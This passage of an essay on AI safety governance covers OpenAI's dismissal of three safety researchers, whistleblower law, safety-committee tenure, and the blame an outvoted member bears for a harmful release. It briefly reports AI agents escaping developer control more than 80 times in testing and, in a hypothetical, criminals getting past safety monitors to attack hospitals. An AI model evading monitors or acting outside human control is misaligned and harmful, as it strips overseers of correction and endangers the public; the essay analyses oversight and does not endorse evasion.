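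On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI opened a leak investigation. Its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood. A week later, OpenAI called them to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. These details come from a Wall Street Journal investigation that Hindustan Times ran as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to 1 October.

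The following week the three published a letter to OpenAI's directors, the SSC, the SAG and the company's Mission Advisory Council. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside safety assessors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to let its researchers talk openly with researchers elsewhere. They also asked for clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they wrote that the company's communications about the case had made former colleagues "afraid to speak".

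OpenAI replied on 9 October that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what they described in the letter. It denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns, and agreed that the whole industry, including OpenAI, needs to commit to keeping models monitorable. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the statement.

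### What the two sides dispute

The main factual dispute is whether the researchers gave confidential information to outsiders. All three say they never did, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. OpenAI told NPR that the researchers had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. The company has not published evidence for either statement.

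They also dispute whether the researchers had permission to talk to outsiders. Balesni says that OpenAI authorised him to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. OpenAI says that it had not approved the use of Signal but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

The third disagreement is about the reasons OpenAI gave for the dismissals. Korbak says someone told him, only verbally and without details, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access to the inbox, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI says it had no problem with the access itself. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*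 (2026), an NPR report, quotes Balesni calling the dismissals "pretextual".

An outsider can't tell from this evidence who is right. OpenAI may have found a serious breach that it can't describe without revealing more secrets. It may also have enforced its rules against critics while ignoring the same conduct by others. Korbak says disappearing messages are a common security practice in Silicon Valley. If so, it would help to know how OpenAI has treated employees who used them with outsiders but had not criticised the company.

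The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, compares the researchers' case with that of Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in April 2024 over an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner says he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, and that he was really dismissed because he took security concerns to the board. By his account, OpenAI told him exactly which action it was dismissing him for. Outsiders could therefore judge whether the punishment fitted the offence, which they cannot do for the three dismissed safety researchers.

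Secrecy about why the employees were dismissed can discourage dissent even if the dismissals were justified. An employee who thinks there is only a one-in-four chance that OpenAI dismissed her colleagues for their views may still decide not to risk her job by raising an unproven doubt about a monitor. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise concerns. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the fear would be understandable.

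Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked Altman on 29 October to promise not to dismiss people who share safety information. They also asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it a reason to dismiss them. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that the lawmakers set a deadline of 13 November. OpenAI does not appear to have published an answer. The lawmakers also cited a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring months before the Hugging Face attack. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

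OpenAI has since disclosed a pilot in which METR and Redwood researchers worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. The dismissals therefore did not end its work with the two groups, which Balesni had feared they might. But METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. Anthropic announced its own arrangement with METR in the same month and told its staff which subjects they may not discuss, including the design of its models. A written list like this is close to what the three had asked OpenAI for, and would make it much easier to check a later accusation of mishandling information.

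### OpenAI's non-disparagement terms

An employer can also use equity to discourage criticism by former staff. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company and to keep the promise secret. Anyone who refused could lose shares that had already vested. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had left the month before, said he gave up equity so that he could criticise OpenAI in future.

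Altman apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares. OpenAI removed the terms and released former employees from them, except where they also bound the company. The change does little to protect current committee members, who have more to fear from losing unvested shares.

### Company reporting channels

An outvoted member could perhaps read OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy broadly enough to cover a bad judgement. Anthropic's rules are narrower and leave out a member who only thinks the risk is too high. The October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy promised staff an anonymous way to report noncompliance to the Responsible Scaling Officer, protection from retaliation, and a route to the board if the report concerned the officer's own conduct.

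An internal promise also depends on the company to keep it. If management retaliates against a member, she will want someone outside the company to have the power to stop the retaliation.

### California's protection for safety staff

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which has applied since January 2026, comes closest to protecting members of a safety committee. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which should include most members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. It does not cover outside directors or unpaid advisers, because they aren't employees.

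The Act protects an employee who reports a violation of the Act, or who reports that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. She must have reasonable cause to believe what she reports, but to report a danger she doesn't have to show that anyone broke a law. She may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or a colleague covered by the Act who can investigate or correct the problem. She is not protected if she reports to journalists or independent research groups, so the Act would probably not have protected the three researchers' conversations with Greenblatt, even if those conversations were entirely about safety.

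A written dissent could itself qualify for protection, because it goes to people with authority over the member, but its wording matters. The three doubters object that nobody knows how often the monitors miss an attack, and a court might not accept this lack of evidence as a "specific and substantial" danger. If they have grounds to believe that the model could cause a catastrophe, they should say so and describe how.

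Even then, the Act's definition of catastrophic risk may exclude their case. It requires a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It covers cyberattacks by a model acting without meaningful human oversight. The doubters mostly fear that criminals will direct the model, and such attacks may fall outside the definition however much damage they cause.

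The ban on violating the Act could help dissenting members more. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, so a company that breaks its own framework can also break state law. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its framework with the GPT-5.3-Codex model. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the model did not need the disputed safeguards because it had not shown long-range autonomy, a conclusion based on indirect tests and the judgement of experts, including the SAG. Other safety researchers disagreed with this reading of the framework. An SAG member who had dissented from that judgement could have reported it to the attorney general as a possible violation.

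Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who files a report, and share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. They must withhold a report from any officer or director accused in it. This gives an outvoted member of the SAG a legal route to the board, which OpenAI's framework does not provide. But the route is too slow for most releases, because a company could launch a model and replace it before the next quarterly report.

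If an employee sues and shows that her disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. A vague claim that she breached trust would therefore be a risky defense. It is less clear whether declining to reappoint her to a committee counts as retaliation when she keeps the same job and pay.

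The attorney general could use such reports. In its November lawsuit, the California Attorney General's Office stated that OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had refused to give details of all the incidents. OpenAI's spokesman called the company's effort to understand them "extensive and transparent", according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). Employees who know the details could send them to the office if their disclosures meet the Act's conditions.

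### European rules and federal bills

The European Union's whistleblower directive protects a wider group, including contractors, shareholders and non-executive directors. It applies to breaches of the EU's AI Act, and "breach" includes conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules without being strictly unlawful. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A member who thinks the safeguards are inadequate might argue that the company is failing in this duty, but a simple disagreement over how much risk to accept would probably not qualify.

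The directive also protects some public disclosures, for example when the authorities have failed to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. California's Act has no equivalent for a covered employee who goes to the press. The directive works through the laws of EU countries, so it will help someone at OpenAI's Irish subsidiary more readily than an SAG member in San Francisco.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, comes closer to protecting dissent as such. Its signs of a healthy attitude to risk in a company include letting staff challenge decisions about systemic risk and not retaliating against workers who, on reasonable grounds, give the authorities information about such risks. These provisions apply even if no law has been broken, but an employee can't rely on the code in court as she could on a statute.

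US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. As introduced, the bill would protect employees and contractors nationwide who report that a company has failed to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger from AI. Protected reports would include some judgements about risk as well as violations of law. Unless Congress passes the bill before its current term ends in January 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again.

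Federal law protects employees of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud, and Anthropic's staff gained this protection when the company went public in November 2026. It does not protect an engineer there who reports only that she thinks a model is too dangerous, but it might if she reports that the company told investors its safeguards worked when its own tests showed otherwise.

| Protection | Whom it covers | Does a judgement that a risk is too high count? |
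|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy | Employees | Possibly, as a concern about implementation |
| Anthropic's noncompliance channel | Staff | No |
| SB 53 | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | Yes, if she reasonably believes there is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk |
| EU whistleblower directive | Workers, contractors, shareholders and directors | Only if the risk points to a breach |
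| EU code of practice | Workers at companies that signed it | Yes, when she informs the authorities |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, as introduced | Employees and contractors | Yes, if the company fails to respond to a substantial and specific danger |

After the Hugging Face attack and before the October dismissals, 15 state attorneys general sent OpenAI a letter asking it to ensure that no one suffered for reporting "any unlawful or harmful activities" (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). This was only a request, but it was broader than most of these rules because the words "or harmful" would cover a dissenter who has no breach to report.

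### Security of tenure

Whistleblower law mostly helps a member after the company has punished her. A committee's charter can make the punishment harder in the first place.

A longer fixed term would help most with the SAG's weakness, yearly reappointment. If the seven members served staggered three-year terms, leadership could replace only two or three in a normal year. A single non-renewable term would be better still, because no member would have to please anyone to be reappointed. The drawback is that good members would leave just when they had learned the job, and a weak one would stay for three years. AI also changes so quickly that a specialist may be out of date by the end of her term. Three years seems a reasonable compromise.

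The charter could also allow removal only for cause, such as repeated absence, a hidden conflict of interest or a serious breach of confidentiality. It should state that votes and written dissents are never grounds for removal. European data protection law similarly protects companies' data protection officers. These officers may be employees, but the company may not dismiss or penalise them for doing their job, and they report directly to its highest level of management. A safety committee member also needs independence from the colleagues whose work she checks.

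The October dismissals show why it matters who decides what counts as cause. Almost any charter would treat the mishandling of sensitive information as grounds for removal, and that is the reason OpenAI gave. A for-cause rule gives a member little protection if the chief executive both makes the accusation and judges it. The SSC could decide instead, after giving her the accusation in writing and hearing her answer. It should also review any plan to dismiss her from the company during her term, because otherwise management could remove her by ending her employment. If she may have leaked a way around the monitors, the company can suspend her access immediately and wait for the SSC's decision before removing her.

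Leadership could also lose the power to appoint members. Directors probably know too little about individual engineers to choose a whole committee, and if they picked from management's list, management would still have most of the influence. It might be enough for the SSC to appoint the chair and two of the other six members. The chair matters most because she makes any final decisions for the SAG, and a chief executive would most like to fill her seat with an ally.

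## What an outvoted member answers for, in law and morals

A member who votes against a release but keeps her seat may later have to account for that release. A court would ask whether she broke a duty to the company. Customers, colleagues and the member herself may ask whether she shares the blame for any harm the release caused, and she could win in court without having a good answer to that question.

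### Directors who lose a vote

Directors on a board committee have a legal reason to get their dissent written down. The Model Business Corporation Act is a template that US states can adopt as their company law. Under section 8.24(d), as enacted in the New Hampshire General Court's *Corporations, Associations, and Proprietors of Common Lands*, a director who is present when the board or one of its committees acts is taken to have agreed to the action. To avoid this, she must object at the start to holding the meeting, have her dissent or abstention entered in the minutes, or give written notice of it to the presiding officer before the meeting ends or to the company immediately afterwards.

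A director who votes no may count as having agreed if the minutes record only that the motion passed. She has little time to correct this, and a full statement of reasons might take her a week, so she should hand the chair a one-line notice of her dissent at the meeting and send the reasons later.

The South Dakota Legislature's *Director presence assent to action taken* provides that a director who votes in favour has no right of dissent. If she votes yes to give the chair a unanimous result, a private memo about her doubts won't help her. The same rule could cause trouble for a committee that votes twice, first on the release and then on carrying it out. If a dissenter votes yes the second time, the minutes should show that she was only promising to do her part.

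These rules determine who assented to a release, but a director can assent without breaching any duty, because companies are allowed to take risks that turn out badly.

Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated, has a narrower rule on recorded dissent. The Delaware Code's *Liability of directors for unlawful payment of dividend or unlawful stock purchase* (2025) makes directors personally liable if they wilfully or negligently pay an unlawful dividend or unlawfully buy back the company's shares. The company can recover the full amount from any one of them. A director who dissented may escape liability by having her dissent entered in the minute book at the time, or immediately after she learns what happened. A director who missed the meeting must also do this to escape liability.

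A director who has to repay an unlawful dividend can claim contributions from the other directors who voted for it or went along with it. If five directors approved an unlawful dividend of $100 million, one of them might have to repay all of it and then try to collect $20 million from each of the other four, assuming equal shares. The rule shows that the law can divide a debt among directors and still hold each of them liable for the full amount, though it doesn't cover releasing a model.

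For a harmful release, the more relevant rule is the duty of oversight. Delaware directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that tells them about serious problems, and must not consciously ignore warnings, or "red flags". This standard is hard to breach. Laster (2023), in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation*, dismissed claims that the directors of McDonald's had ignored warnings about sexual harassment. The directors knew about the problem but had hired consultants, revised policies and introduced new training. Shareholders had to show bad faith, and even a grossly negligent response would not have made the directors liable.

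By this standard, directors who approved a release after an honest look at the evidence would probably not be liable for the damage, even if they were wrong. An outvoted colleague would be even less likely to be liable. Her written dissent may matter more to the majority's legal position than to her own, because it can be a red flag. Once she has told the other directors that nobody has measured how often the monitors miss an attack, they can't say they didn't know. They are not liable if they respond in good faith, which is another reason for the majority to answer a dissent in writing.

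Directors can generally rely in good faith on what the company's officers report to them. If the chair of an internal committee hides a four-to-three split, the directors may have a good excuse for not asking about it. They lose that excuse if the three dissenters take their reasons to the board.

Applying the McDonald's rulings to AI has two limits. Shareholders brought the case on the company's behalf to recover its losses, so a hospital that suffered an attack would need a different kind of claim. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is also part of a nonprofit foundation's board, so a court might not apply rulings about a restaurant business to it unchanged.

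The Financial Reporting Council's *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024* (2024) covers disagreements broader than a single vote. If a director has a concern about the operation of the board or the management of the company that the board can't resolve, the minutes should record it. A non-executive director who resigns with such a concern should give the chair a written statement for circulation to the board. The code applies to companies in certain British listing categories, which may depart from this provision if they explain why.

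The code therefore assumes that a director can have a serious unresolved concern and stay. The code would also suit complaints like those of Jan Leike and David Robinson, who objected to how OpenAI worked over a long period. But it does not free a director from liability just because the minutes record her concern. If a new test shows that the monitors are failing, she has to deal with that result like any other director.

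### Employees on an internal committee

The rules on presumed assent apply to boards and their committees, so they don't cover OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), whose members are company leaders. Some of them may have duties as officers, the senior executives who run parts of a company.

In an earlier opinion in the McDonald's case, Laster held that officers also have a duty of oversight. They must make a good-faith effort to gather the information their jobs require, and must address red flags or report them to their superiors. The defendant was David Fairhurst, the company's head of human resources, whom shareholders accused of ignoring signs of widespread harassment and of harassing staff himself.

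This duty is mostly limited to an officer's own area. A head of sales, for example, doesn't have to build the company's financial reporting system. But any officer might have to report a sufficiently prominent red flag, and an officer with credible information that the company is breaking the law can't ignore it because it falls outside her area. California requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, so an officer who learns that her company has skipped a required test may have to report it, even if testing is somebody else's job.

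An officer, like a director, is liable only if she acted in bad faith. Losing a vote or being wrong is not bad faith. Concealing information is much riskier. Laster discusses an earlier case about the insurer AIG, in which a judge let claims proceed against two senior executives who also sat on the board. The judge found it reasonable to infer that they had known about fraudulent schemes and hidden them from the independent directors.

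The later history of the McDonald's case suggests that few officers will pay damages. Duane Morris, a law firm, reports that Laster dismissed the oversight claims against Fairhurst in March 2023, less than two months after allowing them. He did so because such a claim belongs to the company, whose board normally decides whether to sue. In another case that year, the electric scooter maker Segway itself sued a former officer and lost. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance explains that Segway had to show she had made no good-faith effort to monitor a central compliance risk within her remit.

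It is unclear how many members of a committee like the SAG would count as officers. Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, points out that earlier Delaware cases on a different question suggested a broad definition, which would give oversight duties to many of the vice presidents at large companies. An engineer without such a title is probably not an officer, but she is still her employer's agent. Morris James' *Court of Chancery Delineates Employee Duties in Case of First Impression* describes a 2009 ruling that even a non-essential employee may have to disclose certain conflicts of interest.

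If these rulings apply to AI developers in the way one would expect, members who lose a vote have roughly the following duties.

| Member | What she probably has to do after losing the vote |
|---|---|
| Director on a board committee | Respond in good faith to later warnings about any part of the company |
| Officer in charge of the monitors | Fix what she can, and tell the chief executive or the board about the rest |
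| Officer in charge of something else | Report a very prominent danger, or credible evidence that the company is breaking the law |
| Engineer who is not an officer | Disclose conflicts of interest, and perhaps pass on important facts that her superiors lack |

The second row matters most to a head of security who is among the doubters. If the chair leaves her reasons out of the recommendation, she may have told the committee about the problem but not the people who can act on it, so she should send them her objection herself. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) may have a wider duty than any officer in the table, because the RSO's area is the safety policy itself.

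### Why the five can't excuse one another

Suppose the committee approves a later model by five votes to two. All seven members know that nobody has measured how often the monitors miss an attack. A month after the release, criminals get past the monitors and use the model to shut down several hospitals.

The five are at fault because they approved the release without a measurement that they knew was missing and could have requested. The harm doesn't prove their fault, since even a careful committee would eventually approve a harmful model if it made enough decisions.

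When a committee approves a model five to two, each member of the majority can truthfully say that her vote made no difference, because the model would still have passed four to three if she had voted no. But if this excuse worked for one of them, it would work for all five, and nobody would be to blame for a decision that five people made. In a four-to-three vote, each of the four is decisive. If the excuse were valid, those four could escape blame by persuading a fifth colleague to join them, which can't be right.

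A better test is whether her vote was a necessary part of some group of votes that was enough to pass the release. Four votes are enough, and five members voted yes. Her vote and any three of the other yes votes form such a group, because without hers only three remain. The same is true of every other yes vote, so by this test all five members helped to cause the release, although none of them could have stopped it alone.

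She also didn't know the result when she voted. If she thought that each of her six colleagues had a 60% chance of voting yes, independently of the others, there was about a 28% chance that they would split three to three and leave the decision to her. She exposed other people's hospitals to that risk. Her vote turned out not to be needed, but that was luck and doesn't make her decision any more careful.

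Members also do more than vote. One of the five could have asked for the missing measurement before the meeting, and another might then have agreed with her, which would have been enough to stop the release.

When many officials contribute to an organisation's decisions, it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson gave this difficulty its usual name, the problem of many hands, in a 1980 article. He thought people should judge each official by what that official contributed and knew, rather than blame only the person at the top or everyone together.

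Blame for the committee's vote is easy to assign because the minutes record who voted for what. The manager who gave the testers too little time is harder to judge, as is the engineer who noticed a gap in the monitors and assumed somebody else had reported it. Neither of them voted, but both may be more to blame than a member of the majority who relied on a report that omitted these problems.

On an advisory committee, the five have another excuse, since the chief executive made the final decision. If he relied on their recommendation, they contributed to the release and share responsibility for it. If he had already decided and never read it, they contributed much less, though they still gave careless advice. An adviser can't know beforehand whether the chief executive will rely on her advice, so she should be equally careful either way.

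Christopher Kutz, a philosopher of law, gives a different reason for holding the five responsible. His book *Complicity* (2000) argues that people answer for what they intentionally do together, even if no one person's part made a difference. One of his examples is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. So many aircraft took part that one airman could hardly have changed the result by staying behind, but each airman still joined in destroying the city. The five likewise meant to release the model together, so each answers for the release.

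Even so, some are more to blame than others. A chair who pressed for a quick vote did more to bring about the decision than a member who reluctantly followed her. A specialist who understood what the missing measurement meant has less excuse than a lawyer who didn't.

### When the committee itself is to blame

Sometimes a group makes a bad decision even though no member has behaved badly. By voting on one condition at a time, Anna, Ben and Carla could approve a release that all three opposed. It would be unfair to blame Anna for a result she argued and voted against.

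Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organised group can itself be responsible, because it can face a choice between right and wrong, have the evidence to judge that choice, and control what it does. If outsiders could blame only individuals, there might be nobody to hold responsible for a decision like the one above. Blaming the group also gives its members a reason to change a bad procedure.

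When a safety committee is involved, the company is often a better target for a claim than the committee's members. OpenAI, rather than its Safety Advisory Group (SAG), decides whether to release a model, and it also has the money to compensate a hospital. The hospital shouldn't have to find out how seven people voted before it can ask for help.

One objection to holding a company responsible is that it can't feel guilty, and that its payments come from shareholders and staff, including those who opposed the release. This is a fair complaint about who bears the cost, but it doesn't show that the company did nothing wrong, and somebody still has to repair the damage. List and Pettit also don't treat the group's responsibility as replacing that of its members, so the five in the hospital example can't use the company's responsibility to excuse their own conduct.

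### The two who voted no

How much the two dissenters answer for depends mostly on what else they did.

Suppose first that the outvoted members only voted no. That may have been enough if they knew nothing their colleagues didn't. But suppose one of them had seen the monitors miss an attack in an informal trial and didn't mention it. She needed to change two of the five votes, and telling her colleagues might have changed them. She is responsible for withholding something that could have prevented the release, though she is not responsible for the release in the way the majority is.

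In the second version, they also recorded their reasons, which gave the five something to answer and let anyone who later read the file see the problem. Legally, it may matter only that a director's dissent is in the minutes. Morally, it matters whether the document could have done any good, and a vague page that she wrote to protect herself and sent after the model was in use helps nobody in the hospitals.

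In the third version, the dissenters escalated their objection to the chief executive or the directors. Those people now know what the dissenters know and have the power to stop the release, so most of the responsibility for what happens next moves to them. A dissenter who believed that lives were at risk and could easily have escalated has a lot to explain if she didn't. She has a better excuse if she would probably have lost her job for escalating. Whistleblower protection weakens that excuse because it makes speaking up less risky.

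An outvoted member can become responsible again after the release. If logs from the second week after the release show attackers probing the monitors, and she is one of the few people who read those logs, she has to report it. Her earlier dissent doesn't excuse her from doing so, because nobody had this evidence when she filed it.

The fourth version, in which the dissenters helped to carry out the release, is the hardest case. A member who spends the following week repairing the monitors is making the release less dangerous, and it would be strange to blame her for that. A member who gives customers access to the model is doing what she voted against, and on Kutz's view she has joined in the release, whatever she said in the meeting.

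The outvoted member might answer that a committee can't work if the losers refuse to cooperate, and that she would have expected the others to cooperate if she had won. This is a good defence if she thought the release was a mistake that sensible people could make. Informed colleagues often disagree about how much evidence is enough, and she has some reason to think the five who outvoted her may be right.

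The defence fails if she was convinced that the model would probably be used to attack hospitals. Her no vote then makes her position worse, because it shows that she understood the danger when she helped with the release, whereas the five believed, carelessly, that it was safe. A member in that position should refuse the particular task, even if she stays on the committee and does the rest of her job.

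Speaking for the company raises the same problem. If she tells a hospital that the monitors are sufficient and the hospital buys the model as a result, she has deceived the people who were harmed, and no reasonable duty of support requires her to do that.

### The member who abstained and the member who had left

Suppose one of the two dissenters had abstained instead, so that the vote was five to one. Under the Model Act, a recorded abstention protects a director from presumed assent as well as a dissent does, but the two can be very different morally.

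A member who stepped aside because she had built the monitors did the right thing if she first told her colleagues what she knew about them. A member who abstained because she hadn't read the report answers for not reading it, or for not asking the chair to postpone the vote. The worst case is a member who thought the release was dangerous and abstained to avoid a quarrel. She shared the remaining dissenter's doubts but left the dissenter to raise them alone. She seems to deserve no more credit than a member who studied the evidence, honestly misjudged it and voted yes.

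A member who resigned a month before the vote could argue that her resignation made no difference, because the model would still have passed four to three if she had stayed and voted no in place of one of the five who voted yes. This can't be her whole defence, because those five aren't allowed to use the same argument. A better defence is that she took no part in the release, and that nobody has to keep a job forever because their successor might be less careful.

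The member who resigned can still be responsible for what she did before she left. If she approved the list of attacks that the monitors had to catch, and the list omitted the one that reached the hospitals, she contributed to the failure. The same is true if she knew about a weakness and left without reporting it. A written statement like the one British directors should provide when they resign would deal with most of this, as long as she described the weakness and not only her disappointment.

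### Whether membership alone brings blame

Some people would say that all seven members share the blame simply because they belong to the committee. The two dissenters accepted the same procedure as the others and would have relied on it if they had won. They also received a salary and status from the position. Their presence made the committee look more careful, which may have persuaded customers to trust the release.

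This is partly right, especially about a member who stayed through years of ignored objections. She chose to keep lending the committee her name, and she can be blamed for that choice if she had good reason to think it misled people and prevented nothing. But a rule that blamed every member equally would treat the two who tried to stop the release the same as the five who approved it. It would also discourage cautious people from joining safety committees, and the hospitals would be no safer if those seats went to people who didn't worry about sharing the blame.

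Committee membership seems to create a duty to help afterwards more clearly than it creates guilt. All seven members should explain to investigators what the committee knew and help repair the monitors. The two dissenters owe this help because they know the system and belong to the body that approved it. They can give it without pretending they supported the release.

The opposite view, that a dissenter who used every available step bears no blame at all, is mostly right, because it makes little sense to blame someone for a decision she did everything she could to prevent. But she could nearly always have done one more thing, such as writing to another director, going to the attorney general, resigning or calling a journalist. If she had to take all of these steps over each disagreement, no honest member could meet the standard, and she would have to resign the first time she was outvoted.

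It is reasonable to expect an outvoted member to take steps in proportion to the danger she saw and the chance that they would help. If a release might embarrass the company, a recorded objection is enough. If she has strong evidence that people will die, she should go to the directors and, if they do nothing, to the authorities, even if this does some harm to her career. She doesn't have to give up everything she owns for a small chance of being heard.

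An outvoted member should also have taken the steps carefully. A member who objects to nearly every release, safe or not, will eventually have a dissent on file against one that goes wrong. If she, like the majority, hadn't read the report on this model, she was no more careful than they were and avoided their mistake only out of habit.
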